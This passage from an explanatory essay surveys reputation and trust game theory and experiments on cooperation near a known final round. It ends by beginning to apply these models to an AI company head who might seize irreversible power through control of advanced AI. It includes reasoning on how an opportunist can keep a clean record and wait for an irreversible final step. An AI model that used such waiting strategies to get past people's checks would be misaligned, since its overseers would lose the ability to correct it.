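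This makes committed types easier to justify but doesn't reduce their number, because the construction works for every rule, including the one that has Row exploit Column in two rounds out of five. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their models are just as sensitive to the choice of types. They also leave open how much of the result holds if all players know their own payoffs, as we would normally assume of a person deciding whether to break a promise.

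The construction also fails if the uncertainty about payoffs is too small. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, defecting is better by 1 in every round. If it is common knowledge that all payoffs are within 0.4 of those in the table, then defecting is better for every possible type, and both players defect throughout a game of any length. The players must think the game might not be a prisoner's dilemma, and being unsure how much a player gains by defecting is not enough.

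Pei's model narrows the possibilities. All its types know their payoffs and rank the outcomes of a round the same way, so a theorist cannot add a type with unusual preferences chosen to produce a desired result. Pei derives from this the highest payoff each type can earn and, for most types, how often they honour and betray trust when they earn that payoff. But the model has no last round, and it doesn't exclude equilibria in which trusters never trust and every type earns 0.

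## When the last decision outweighs all earlier ones

In the models so far, every round has the same stakes. But a treasurer may manage the petty cash for years before anyone hands over the pension fund, and an opportunist in that job may prefer to leave the petty cash alone and wait. A larger final prize makes waiting more attractive, but it also makes trusters more careful about granting the prize, so the outcome depends on whether the opportunist needs their consent to get it.

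### When an enemy stops acting as a friend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust somebody with uncertain motives. Only actions can demonstrate reliability, so people build a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, summarize this by saying that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone exploits their reputation. German intelligence did something similar in the Second World War when it took over a Soviet spy network's radio transmissions and, at first, kept sending Moscow accurate and important reports.

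Later work often uses a simple form of Sobel's game. In each round a sender learns which of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, is true and sends a report to a receiver, who then picks a number between 0 and 1. The receiver loses the square of the distance between that number and the true state, multiplied by the round's stakes. A friend always reports truthfully, while an enemy wants the receiver to lose as much as possible. The receiver learns the truth after each round, so a single lie exposes the enemy. From then on the receiver ignores the reports, picks ½, and loses a quarter of the stakes each round.

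Suppose two rounds remain, round 2 with stakes *x* and then round 1, the last, with stakes *y*. Let *p* be the sender's reputation for being a friend. In round 1 an enemy has no later round in which to use its reputation, so if *p* is above ½, it lies. The receiver, who still leans towards the report, loses *p*²*y*. Against a known enemy the receiver would lose only *y*/4, so the reputation is worth (*p*² − ¼)*y* to the enemy.

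If the receiver fully believes the report in round 2, a lie does damage of *x* and the truth does none. The enemy therefore tells the truth for certain in round 2 only if

*x* ≤ (*p*² − ¼)*y*.

With a reputation of 0.6, the bracket is 0.11, so the last round must count about nine times as much as the round before it. With a reputation of 0.9, less than twice as much is enough. With a reputation of ½ or lower, the condition cannot hold for any *y*, because the receiver would ignore the last report unless the sender's reputation had first improved. Some enemies must then lie early, so that a truthful early report raises the sender's reputation.

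If the condition fails, the receiver expects some lies and trusts the report less. Let *f* be the probability of a false report in round 2 and *p*′ the reputation after a true one. The enemy cashes in if

*x*(1 − 2*f*) > (*p*′² − ¼)*y*.

The left side is the extra damage from lying now, and the right side is what a clean record would be worth in the last round. With a reputation of 0.6, the enemy lies for certain in round 2 if round 2 counts at least 3.75 times as much as round 1. Between the earlier ratio and 3.75, the enemy randomizes between lying and telling the truth.

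In longer games with one especially important round, enemies seldom wait until that round to lie. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, study a version with one key round. Suppose the fifth of twenty rounds counts five times as much as any other, and 20% of senders are friends. In sequential equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth four times and then lies in the key round only about 14% of the time. If the key round counts ten times as much, the figure is 18%. If most enemies waited, receivers would benefit from four rounds of good information and then discount the key report, so an enemy would do better to lie earlier.

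An enemy may also be able to exploit the public's trust more than once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is unreliable. The public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate asset prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

### A small test before a large prize

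The next example is original, and its numbers are illustrative. It uses the trust game with two rounds and a prior of 0.6.

| | Early round (round 2) | Last round (round 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust threshold τ | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| What an opportunist can gain | 1 more by betraying than by honouring (*g* = 1) | A prize worth 100 in all (*G* = 100) |

In the early round, honouring earns the trustee 1 and betraying earns 2.

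In equilibrium, opportunists must mix between honouring and betraying the early round, as in the equal-stakes game with a prior of 0.1. They honour it just often enough that a clean record raises a player's reputation from 0.6 to 0.99.

Let *h* be the probability that an opportunist honours the early round. By Bayes' rule,

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*h*) = 0.99,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.015. About 98.5% of opportunists therefore betray early. The early truster expects the trustee to honour with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.015, or about 0.61, which is above 0.5, and so trusts.

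Opportunists will mix only if waiting is worth exactly as much as betraying. Let *r* be the probability that the last truster trusts somebody with a clean record. Betraying early earns 2, and waiting earns 1 + 100*r*, so

*r* = *g*/*G* = 0.01.

The last truster is indifferent at a reputation of 0.99 and can therefore trust one time in a hundred.

Of 10,000 trustees, 6,000 are principled and 4,000 are opportunists. About 3,939 opportunists betray in the early round, so 61 still have clean records, as do all 6,000 principled trustees. The last trusters trust about 61 of these 6,061 people, of whom 60 are principled and fewer than one is an opportunist. They turn away the other 5,940 principled trustees despite their clean records.

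A bigger prize changes little for the opportunist. If *G* were 1,000, the last truster would trust one time in a thousand, so waiting would still be worth 1 on average. The share of opportunists who betray early would not change, because it depends only on the prior and the last trust threshold.

The same happens when the stakes change in an example from Salonen and Wiberg. A board fills a post five times, choosing each time between a safe candidate and a more capable one who may have a hidden agenda. When all five terms matter equally to the capable candidate, they hide the agenda in the first three terms, sometimes reveal it in the fourth and always follow it in the fifth. After a clean fourth term, the board reappoints them with probability ½. If the last term mattered fifty times as much to the candidate, that probability would have to fall to 1/100, but the candidate would behave as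 before.

These results assume equilibrium play, but a real truster may not know *G* or may not refuse often enough. If opportunists expected the last truster to trust clean records even 2% of the time, waiting would be worth 2 instead of 1, so they would all wait and the early round would expose nobody.

### Power that nobody has to grant

Now suppose the last round doesn't require anyone's consent. A trustee who betrays in the early round loses the position, but one who still holds it afterwards automatically gains the power to take the prize. An opportunist can betray early for 2, or honour the trust for 1 and take 100 later, so every opportunist waits.

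The early truster can safely trust, because both types of trustee honour that trust. A perfect record therefore leaves the trustee's reputation at 0.6. In the last round opportunists betray, so the overall chance of betrayal is 40%, the same as the prior probability that the trustee is an opportunist.

If even an early betrayal would not cost the trustee the position, opportunists have no reason to wait, so they betray in both rounds. The early round then reveals every trustee's type, but nobody can use that information to keep an opportunist out of the position.

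| Of 10,000 trustees | Last truster can refuse | Clean record is enough | Power comes regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who betray early | 3,939 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Trustees who get the power | 61 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Betrayals in the last round | 0.6 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Trusters may also be unsure whether anyone will ask them. Suppose a trustee with a clean record gets the power without consent with probability *w*, and otherwise the last truster decides. An opportunist who waits can then expect to gain at least 100*w*, which exceeds the early gain of 1 when *w* is above 0.01. With *w* = 0.02, every opportunist behaves well early, so the reputation stays at 0.6 and the last truster, if asked, refuses everybody. Opportunists still get the power and betray in 0.8% of all cases, more than a hundred times as often as when the last truster can always refuse. In general, opportunists stop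 revealing themselves in the early round once the chance of bypassing the trusters exceeds *g*/*G*.

The right to refuse in the early round is valuable if trusters understand where early trust leads. The early truster above cares only about the early round. Suppose instead that the same truster also bears the consequences of the last round, gaining 1 from honoured trust in either round and losing 99 from a betrayal in the last. Trusting early then has an expected payoff of 1 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 99, or −38, so the truster refuses at the start. Trusting would be worthwhile only with a prior of at least 0.98. The early round has effectively become the last decision, and it comes before the trustee has had a chance to build any record.

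### How much a test has to tempt

In the example, testing people with small sums first reveals who is principled, but only because passing the test is worth so little. If trusters want to grant the prize to a share *r* of those who pass, the test must offer a temptation of at least *rG*, or opportunists will behave well and wait for the prize. To trust half of those with clean records, trusters would need an early test that tempts an opportunist with at least 50.

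The same test must not expose the trusters to too much loss. The trustee's reputation has to reach 0.99 after the test, so with a prior of 0.6, the overall chance that the trustee honours trust during it is at most 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. Trusters will run the test only if its threshold, the minimum chance of honouring they require, is no higher than this. A good test therefore tempts the trustee strongly but exposes the truster to only a modest loss. Such tests may be hard to find, because an opportunist's gain usually comes at someone else's expense.

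In *Collateral and Reputation* (2025), a borrower pledges an asset against a loan. If the asset's price falls, defaulting becomes more tempting, so a borrower who repays anyway gives lenders stronger evidence of honesty than in the years when the price was high and default didn't pay.

Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989) describes a more favourable pattern, in which incentive problems can be most severe for borrowers with very short records and become less severe for those who acquire a good reputation. A good record is then worth keeping. But that protects lenders only as long as the borrower's future is worth more than what the borrower could take today, and one very large final loan would make taking the money worth more.

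### How fast stakes may rise

If the large decision can be split up, trusters can raise the stakes in steps. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) works out the best steps for an adviser and a decision-maker when a fixed total of stakes is spread over a known number of rounds. The adviser learns which of two states is true and reports it. The decision-maker either has the same aims as the adviser or has a bias *b*, and so prefers a decision *b* higher than the one the adviser wants. Acting on the bias reveals it, and the adviser then stops giving useful information. The decision-maker is thus the trustee, and the adviser places trust by reporting honestly.

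Resisting the bias in a round with stakes *s* costs the decision-maker *b*²*s*. Doing without information in the next round, with stakes *s*′, costs *s*′/4. These are equal when

*s*′ = 4*b*²*s*.

Atakan and colleagues derive this rule for every round. If *b* is 1, stakes quadruple each round, so a three-round relationship puts about 5% of the total in the first round, 19% in the second and 76% in the last. A biased decision-maker gives in at once if stakes rise more slowly. If they rise faster, and the adviser keeps believing anyone with a clean record, a biased decision-maker always waits and the adviser learns nothing from the record. When the bias is larger, stakes need to start smaller and grow faster.

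With *b* = 1 and a 10% prior chance of an unbiased decision-maker, reputation starts to rise four rounds from the end, as in the equal-stakes trust game with τ = 0.5 and the same prior. In that game, trusters had to randomly turn away many people with clean records to keep opportunists indifferent. Here, the choice of rising stakes keeps opportunists indifferent, so in a game of at least four rounds the adviser never withholds information from somebody with a clean record.

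This arrangement only delays betrayal. In the last round, which carries about three quarters of the total stakes, a decision-maker with a perfect record is still biased with probability ½ and, if biased, follows that bias. Atakan and colleagues show that the adviser nevertheless prefers this arrangement to learning the decision-maker's type at the start. A decision-maker known to be biased gets no honest advice and follows the bias in every round, while a biased one with a reputation to protect behaves well some of the time. With *b* = 1 and a 70% prior chance of bias, the adviser's expected loss is 0.72 under the best steps and 0.875 if the type is known at the start.

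Stakes should not always rise, however. If *b* is below ½, the rule makes them fall. The reason is easiest to see in the trust game, where honouring trust already earns the trustee something. Suppose that trusters always trust a clean record. Betraying at stakes *s* gains the trustee *gs*, and one more round of trust at stakes *s*′ is worth (1 + *g*)*s*′. An opportunist is indifferent only if

*s*′ = *s* · *g*/(1 + *g*).

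With *g* = 9, stakes must fall by a tenth each round, or an opportunist gains by waiting to betray trust. Rising stakes keep an opportunist indifferent only when behaving well is worse for that person than losing the relationship, which is what a large bias means in the advice game. In other cases, a last round with much higher stakes than the others is close to the opposite of what trusters would choose.

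An impatient opportunist is less willing to delay betrayal, so trusters have more freedom to raise the stakes. If the opportunist's discount factor is β, stakes can change by a factor of up to *g*/(β(1 + *g*)) per round before waiting becomes worthwhile. With *g* = 9 and β = 0.8, they can grow by 12.5% a round, and so increase a hundredfold in about 40 rounds. With β = 0.95, they must still fall each round.

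### Starting small in a partnership

Joel Watson studied partnerships with no fixed end, in which each side is unsure of the other's type. As Atakan and colleagues summarise the model, a bad type prefers to betray, which benefits that player, harms the partner and ends the game, while a good type prefers to cooperate as long as the partner does. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the partners jointly choose how the stakes change over time. They generally start small and raise the stakes, the types separate quickly, and two good types can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

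Starting small makes this possible because a lower initial stake reduces the possible loss without reducing the value of finding a good partner. Suppose a good partner is only 1% likely and finding one is worth 10, while a player who meets a bad partner loses the initial stake *s*. Starting is worthwhile if 0.01 × 10 is at least 0.99 × *s*, which holds for any stake up to about 0.1. A more pessimistic player can start with a smaller stake.

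Small early stakes expose bad partners only if the larger stakes don't come too soon. A bad partner who expects full stakes next week has good reason to behave well this week. After the first rounds, most bad partners have revealed themselves, so two partners who are still cooperating would both prefer to go straight to full stakes instead of raising them gradually. But if bad partners foresee this, they will behave well until then, and the early rounds will no longer separate them from good partners.

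The 2002 model avoids the problem by assuming that the partners commit to a path of stakes. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), Watson instead requires a path that the partners would not later agree to change, and under a strong version of that requirement the quick separation no longer occurs. People who cannot commit to being patient may therefore learn about each other more slowly.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, explain the same trade-off for a prisoner's dilemma played twice with a fixed total at stake. Their players differ in how sure they must be that a partner will cooperate before they want to cooperate themselves. Moving some of the stakes to the second round makes early cooperation less risky and gives people more reason to encourage later cooperation. But it also leads more of the reluctant cooperators to imitate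 willing ones in the first round, so cooperation there is a weaker sign of cooperation in the second, where defecting is now more tempting. The paper concludes that the second round should be larger, "but not too much larger". In its data, joint earnings were highest with roughly 60% to 67% of the total in the second round, so a last round with 99% of the stakes is well outside that range.

### When the last step cannot be divided

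All these arrangements assume that somebody can choose the size of each step. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, gives the example of an official who hires a firm for a public project lasting up to three years. Each year the official can give the firm a share of the remaining work or stop. A bridge that is one third finished, for example, can go to another builder. If the first year's share is too large, a bad firm has no reason to protect its reputation, so the official should begin with a small one.

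The two-round example shows how much dividing the last round can help. Suppose the last round is split into 100 equal slices, each with one hundredth of every payoff, and trusters see how the trustee handled each slice before they grant the next. If honouring the undivided round would have earned the trustee 1, honouring a slice earns 0.01 and betraying it earns 1. The trust threshold is still 0.99.

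With a prior of 0.6, the final phase covers the last 51 slices. Opportunists honour the early round and the first 49 slices, since doing so earns them 0.49 and still lets them take a full slice afterwards. From the second slice of the final phase on, trusters trust with probability 0.99 on each slice. They therefore trust a principled trustee to the end with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, compared with 1% when the prize came in one piece. In about 32% of all cases, an opportunist betrays some slice, but takes only one hundredth of the prize because trusters withhold the rest.

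That last condition is essential. Suppose a trustee who receives the thirtieth slice could use it to take the remaining 70 without asking. The decision about that slice is then the trusters' last, and the slice is worth 71 to an opportunist instead of 1. To keep opportunists from waiting for it, trusters can grant it to people with clean records only about 1.4% of the time. Even if the threshold for that decision stays at 0.99, a principled trustee's chance of getting past it falls back to about 1%.

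So trusters gain little from a long series of small steps if one of them is irreversible, as the step to controlling the most advanced AI might be. Their safety depends on the largest amount that a trustee can take before anyone can respond. An opportunist can gain at most 1 by cheating on an earlier slice, and good conduct in all of them is consistent with waiting for 71. If trusters don't know which step is irreversible, they may grant it after a clean record, as they would any other. An opportunist who does know can wait for it.

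## What experiments and markets show about cooperation near the end

People who play a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round usually cooperate for most of the game and stop near the end. Experimenters have found more cooperation than backward induction predicts since the first trial in 1950. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) counts that trial among the origins of the subject. The reputation models predict this pattern, but so do other explanations. Players may still be learning how the game works. They may see that cooperation won't work in the last round but reason back no more than a step or two from there. Some may like to cooperate but stop when others exploit them.

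A late collapse in cooperation therefore doesn't tell us much. The useful experiments change something that matters in one explanation and not in another, such as how much practice people have had or what they know about their partner. (Experimenters count rounds from the start, so below "the eighth of ten rounds" has two more after it. A "game" is a whole series of rounds with one partner.)

### Cooperation is learned first and then shortened

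In an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, published in 1986, subjects played 25 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Embrey and colleagues summarise the results in an online appendix. The share of play in which both players cooperated until somebody defected, and then both defected to the end, rose from 17.8% in the first five games to 95.6% in the last five. The round in which subjects planned to defect first also moved earlier, from an average of 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

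This looks like subjects slowly learning backward induction from experience. However, Selten and Stoecker had to infer some of the intentions from written comments and stated expectations. The group of subjects included in the average also changed from game to game, which may explain some of the drop.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, seemed to find that cooperation lasted longer as players gained experience. Their subjects played 20 games of ten rounds. On average, the first defection came before the second round in the first game and after the fifth round in the last game.

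Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the data of 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University, in which each subject played 20 or 30 games. They concluded that two kinds of learning move the average round of first defection in opposite directions. Beginners defect, go back to cooperating and defect again. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate as long as the partner does, up to some chosen round, and defect from then on. This removes the stray early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But the best reply to a partner who will stop cooperating in the eighth round is to stop in the seventh, so subjects gradually choose earlier thresholds.

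In the games of eight or more rounds, less than half of play fitted a threshold strategy in the subjects' first game. By their last game, more than three quarters did in all but one treatment. In the version of the new experiment that most favoured cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Someone who looked only at the average round of first defection could miss this shift towards earlier breakdown.

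None of this is in the 1982 models, whose players work out the whole game before they start. The models might still describe where people end up after enough practice, if the creeping ever stops.

### How far the unravelling goes

A single laboratory session is too short to show what happens to cooperation in the long run. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) therefore had the same people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays. Of the 113 people recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, 94 finished. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds against anonymous, randomly chosen partners, and those who finished played about 375 games each. On the scale used earlier, each player earned 1 when both cooperated, while a lone defector earned 2 and their partner lost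 1.

For about a week, people defected earlier each day. After day 7, the researchers detected no further day-to-day change, and between 15% and 20% of games still had no defection. A game stays free of defection only if neither player is willing to defect first, so a rate of 16% implies that about 40% of players were of this kind (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). This estimate is consistent with the individual records from the stable period, when 36 of the 94 players cooperated as long as their partner did in at least 80% of their games. From the second day on, these players earned clearly less than everyone else.

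Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators, and they come close to the committed type of the theory. A short calculation suggests why their presence would stop the unravelling. Let *s* be their share of the population, and suppose that everybody else defects when *k* rounds remain. A player who joins in gets 2 from a resilient cooperator and 0 from anybody else, or 2*s* on average. A player who instead holds out until the last round gets *k* + 1 from a resilient cooperator and −1 from anybody else, or *s*(*k* + 1) − (1 − *s*) on average. Holding out is better if

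*k* > 1/*s*.

With *s* = 0.4, holding out pays once defection has crept back to the eighth of ten rounds, when three rounds remain. In the stable period, the players who were not resilient cooperators first defected at about round 8.2 on average. With *s* = 0.1, holding out would pay only in a game of more than ten rounds, so defection would creep all the way back to the first round. Mao and colleagues also found a critical share of about 10% when they simulated players who learn from experience. Cooperation unravelled completely below that share, but with 40% it was still stable after 4,000 games.

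The calculation also shows roughly how small the chance of a principled player can be. One in a hundred may be enough to sustain cooperation in a game of several hundred rounds, but it would not have been enough here.

The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to other settings, because the temptation to defect was mild, cooperation was unusually high from the first day, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again over the month. Some resilient cooperators said they cared about fairness or their partner's welfare, but others said that cooperating was rational in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason beyond the rule they followed. Some of them might not have kept cooperating over a few months of a different game. Even in this experiment, some people who at first looked like committed cooperators gave in after days of being exploited, so a single session would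 have overstated the number of committed cooperators.

Simulations differ on whether the unravelling ends. Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning rule for each of their subjects and let the simulated subjects play on. In the version most favourable to cooperation, most still cooperated in the opening round long after a real session would have ended, but cooperation was still declining after 1,000 games. In the other three versions, opening cooperation soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative subjects made only a limited difference. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) reported a similar result from evolutionary simulations, in which cooperation flourished for long periods before dying out.

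The two simulations disagree mostly because Mao and colleagues assume that cooperators never change, whereas Embrey and colleagues assume that they keep adjusting to what happens to them. The month-long experiment is better evidence on this point than either simulation, because in it the same 36 people refused to adjust over hundreds of games. Nobody knows whether they would have held out for a year.

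### Changing the partner

If people cooperate to protect a reputation, they should cooperate less when they can't build one, and more when they have more reason to think their partner might be committed. Andreoni and Miller varied both conditions. Each subject made 200 choices in one of four settings, which Embrey and colleagues describe.

| Setting | Partner |
|---|---|
| Partners | The same person for ten rounds, 20 times over |
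| Strangers | A new person in every round |
| Computer, 50% | As in Partners, but with an even chance of facing a program that plays tit-for-tat |
| Computer, 0.1% | As in Partners, but with one chance in a thousand of facing the program |

Cooperation was highest when subjects were likely to meet the tit-for-tat program and lowest in the Strangers setting. By the end of the session, opening-round cooperation was above 60% in every setting except Strangers. In those settings, cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and dropped below 10% in the last. This supports the reputation models, since neither a taste for cooperating nor confusion about the rules explains why the likelihood of meeting the program mattered so much. A one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting it made no detectable difference compared with Partners, which is unsurprising because so small a chance adds little to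 what subjects believe if they already suspect that some people are principled.

Players were right to suspect that some of the others were altruistic. Andreoni and Miller found that cooperation among strangers persisted through 200 single encounters, in which nobody could gain from a reputation, and concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruistic people. Strategic imitation partly depends on these people, because if nobody were altruistic, pretending to be would stop working once people found out.

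In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) tried to measure how much altruism and reputation each contribute to cooperation. Forty students played 20 single encounters, arranged so that nothing a player did could affect any later partner. They cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten and 22% in the last ten. Another 30 students played ten single encounters for practice and then two games of ten rounds. They cooperated 52% of the time in the first game and 57% in the second. Cooper and colleagues estimated that about one student in eight was an altruist, too few to explain how often the second group cooperated.

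The reputation model also fit individual behavior poorly. Only 15 of 60 individual records, and 3 of 30 pairs, were fully consistent with it. In the version that Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation should have started at almost 70% and fallen below 10% by the fifth round, but it stayed above 50% through the ninth.

Cooper and colleagues tested a strict reading of the model, in which everybody is selfish and only suspects others of being altruists, so they counted any cooperation in the last round as contradicting it. But a player who really was committed would cooperate in that round, and almost a quarter of the choices there were cooperative. Their predicted path also assumes that the suspected type enjoys mutual cooperation and that selfish players randomise from early on. If players instead suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat, the model predicts that cooperation lasts longer.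 The data therefore reject only one choice of type and equilibrium, though it is also a weakness of the theory that it allows so many others.

Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens separated motives more directly by letting people choose differently in the last round. In their prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's move, and the end was uncertain. Players could submit one move to be used if the current round was the last and another if it was not. According to Cox and colleagues, between one third and two thirds of the second players who cooperated did so only if the game would go on. The others cooperated even in the last round, when they had nothing left to gain.

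### Showing people the record

Cox and colleagues designed an experiment to remove the uncertainty that the reputation models rely on. At Ohio State University, 264 subjects played ten-round games in which one player moves first and the other replies. Each subject played five games against different partners, without knowing that anyone else would see the results, and then five more against new partners. In one treatment, both players in the later games saw everything the other had done in the first five. In the other treatment, only the second mover saw the first mover's record.

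If a second mover's record shows cooperation until the ninth round and then betrayal in game after game, the first mover knows that this player is an opportunist, and both know that the record is visible. This is close to the public discovery that should end cooperation at once. In theory, the first mover should defect from the first round on, and the second mover should stop pretending to be principled.

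Cooperation did not fall when the second mover's record was open. Both players cooperated slightly more than when it was hidden, though the difference could be chance (a gap that large would have a 6% to 7% probability if there were no real effect). Of the second movers whose records marked them as opportunists, only 26% behaved as outright defectors in the later games, and 55% cooperated more steadily than before. Among first movers who had rarely trusted anyone in the first five games, 73% became trusting when they could see records, compared with about a third when they could not.

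Cox and colleagues suggest that people use a partner's record to predict what that partner will do. Someone who has repeatedly cooperated for eight rounds will probably do so again, so it is worth cooperating with them for seven rounds, whatever their motive. Players who reason this way don't consider what their partner will infer from knowing that both have seen the record. In this account, even a player who thinks their partner is equally likely to defect in any round will cooperate until the second-to-last round.

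The result is strong evidence against the 1982 explanation of cooperation in short laboratory games. Records still mattered, since first movers who were initially trusting cooperated for fewer rounds with a partner whose record was bad. But people cared much more about what their partner was likely to do, and for how long, than about whether the partner was principled.

### How far ahead players look

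Longer games produce more early cooperation. A popular explanation is that most people can reason backward through two rounds but nobody can do so through ten. Embrey and colleagues tested this by separately varying the length of the game and the strength of the temptation to defect.

Take a player who considers only two plans, cooperating until the partner defects and always defecting. In a game of *N* rounds, with temptation *a* and victim's payoff *b*, cooperating is the better plan if the chance that the partner also starts by cooperating is at least

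−*b* / (*N* − *a* − *b*).

More rounds lower this number even for a player who reasons perfectly, because cooperation can produce gains for longer while the possible loss stays the same.

| Payoffs | Rounds | Chance needed | Opening-round cooperation after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 3.5, *b* = −2.83 | 4 | 0.85 | About 20% |
| *a* = 3.5, *b* = −2.83 | 8 | 0.39 | Mostly 40% to 60% |
| *a* = 2, *b* = −1.42 | 4 | 0.41 | Mostly 40% to 60% |
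| *a* = 2, *b* = −1.42 | 8 | 0.19 | Close to 90% |

The games in the two middle rows require almost the same confidence in the partner, and opening cooperation was about the same in both, even though one has eight rounds to reason through and the other has four. If the difficulty of reasoning through the rounds had produced the cooperation, the eight-round game should have had more of it. Subjects seem to have responded to the odds rather than to the number of rounds.

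Players don't look far ahead near the end. John Kagel and Peter McGee had teams of two play against each other and recorded the discussions within each team. As Embrey and colleagues report, the teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be doing the same. This amounts to one step of backward induction per game, which would make defection start gradually earlier from one game to the next, as Selten and Stoecker saw. This reasoning also differs from that in the reputation models, where opportunists think about what others believe of them.

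Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth found evidence of simpler learning. They gave some subjects fixed payoffs and others random payoffs with the same average. Subjects with random payoffs were slower to learn to cooperate early on and to defect near the end, as one would expect if they were mainly repeating what had recently paid. A player who calculates average payoffs would treat the two alike.

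Some people apparently depart from the best strategy because they already have a habit of cooperating, not because they reason badly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, so generosity towards the other player could hardly be their motive. Cognitive differences predicted who made strategic errors, while other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation.

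Players also cooperate more when they can react quickly. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea compared games of eight rounds with a version in which players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and found much more cooperation in the latter. This fits Kreps and Wilson's argument that more frequent dealings shorten the final phase. But in continuous time cooperation can survive without any doubt about motives, because a player who defects first gains almost nothing before the other responds. The finding therefore supports the advice to deal often and in small amounts, but it doesn't show which theory is right.

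### Lenders, borrowers and the prior people bring with them

In the lending game, experimenters can set the prior by choosing how many borrowers have payoffs that favour repaying, which is impossible with real reputations. After Camerer and Weigelt's subjects had played the eight-round game many times, their behaviour roughly matched the sequential equilibrium. Ordinary borrowers repaid early on and reneged more and more often towards the end. But they repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted.

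Camerer and Weigelt explained the gap with a "homemade prior". Lenders behaved as if another 17% of borrowers, besides those with special payoffs, would repay out of private inclination. If lenders expect that, an ordinary borrower can rationally repay for longer. In the version where a third of borrowers had the special payoffs, adding 0.17 raises the prior to about one half. With the trust threshold of 0.79, this shortens the final phase from five rounds to three.

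Camerer and Weigelt ran further games in which no borrower had the special payoffs, so the homemade 17% was the whole prior. Cox and colleagues report that the predictions fitted surprisingly well. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the reputation models, because it tested the 17%, which had been added to make the theory fit, on new data.

John Neral and Jack Ochs repeated the experiment in 1992 and, with the same payoffs, got much the same results. Then they changed the borrower's payoffs. The model predicts, oddly, that lenders trust more readily in the final phase when borrowers are more tempted. Play changed systematically, but in the opposite direction. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could reconcile the model with this result.

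Schmidt later fitted several amended models to the data of both experiments, including one in which players expect occasional mistakes. Some fitted each data set well, but the size of the amendment had to differ between designs, so a prior of 17% cannot be assumed to apply in other settings. The data support the broad prediction of good conduct early and growing risk near the end, but not the finely balanced randomising that produces the exact numbers.

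### One round that matters more than the rest

The stakes are the same in every round of these experiments except Ettinger and Jehiel's, which comes closest to the case of a last decision that outweighs the others. In equilibrium, hostile senders in their game tell the truth up to the key round and then lie in it only 14% to 18% of the time.

In the laboratory, hostile senders used this tactic about a quarter of the time, and it earned them more than the other strategies people tried. It worked because most receivers were no more cautious in the key round than before, as long as the sender had not yet lied. Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to coarse reasoning: many people form a general impression of a sender's honesty and apply it to every round, without considering that a dishonest sender would wait for the key round to lie.

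This outcome is worse for trusters than the models predict, even though the population had the relevant facts. In the last section's examples, trusters restrained opportunists by refusing people with clean records 99 times out of 100. Real trusters may refuse far less often.

### Sellers and markets that disappear

The final phase is harder to observe in markets than in the laboratory, because researchers seldom know when a trader decided to leave. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed the feedback histories of eBay sellers. A seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of about 5% into a decline of about 8%. Shortly before sellers left the site, they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

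That could happen because sellers ran down their reputations once they had no more use for them, or because businesses got into trouble, served their customers badly and then closed. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, so bad ratings may well cause some of the exits.

The motive is less ambiguous in darknet markets, which are hidden websites for mostly illegal goods. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and the operator often holds the money until the goods arrive. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest of these markets, shut the site and disappeared with millions of dollars' worth of their users' bitcoin, which traders call an exit scam. Honest service had attracted the deposits, and the more successful the market became, the more the operators could take on any given day. They already held the money, so they didn't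 need anyone's approval to take it.

This one famous theft fits the case in which an opportunist needs only a clean record, but we can't infer from it how often operators steal, or how many would if they could. Some markets have since offered escrow in which two of three parties (buyer, seller and operator) must sign before any money moves, so the operator can no longer take it alone.

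## What the models predict for AI leaders near a decisive moment

The head of a leading AI company might one day face a decisive moment, when control of advanced AI could give them power that others can no longer take back. This section applies the reputation models to the question of whether concern for reputation would keep that person from seizing such power. Nobody appears to have applied the models to this case before, so the mapping is original, as are all calculations without a named source.

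| In the trust game | At an AI company |
|---|---|
| Trustee | The company's head |
| Trusters | Staff, directors, investors, customers and governments |
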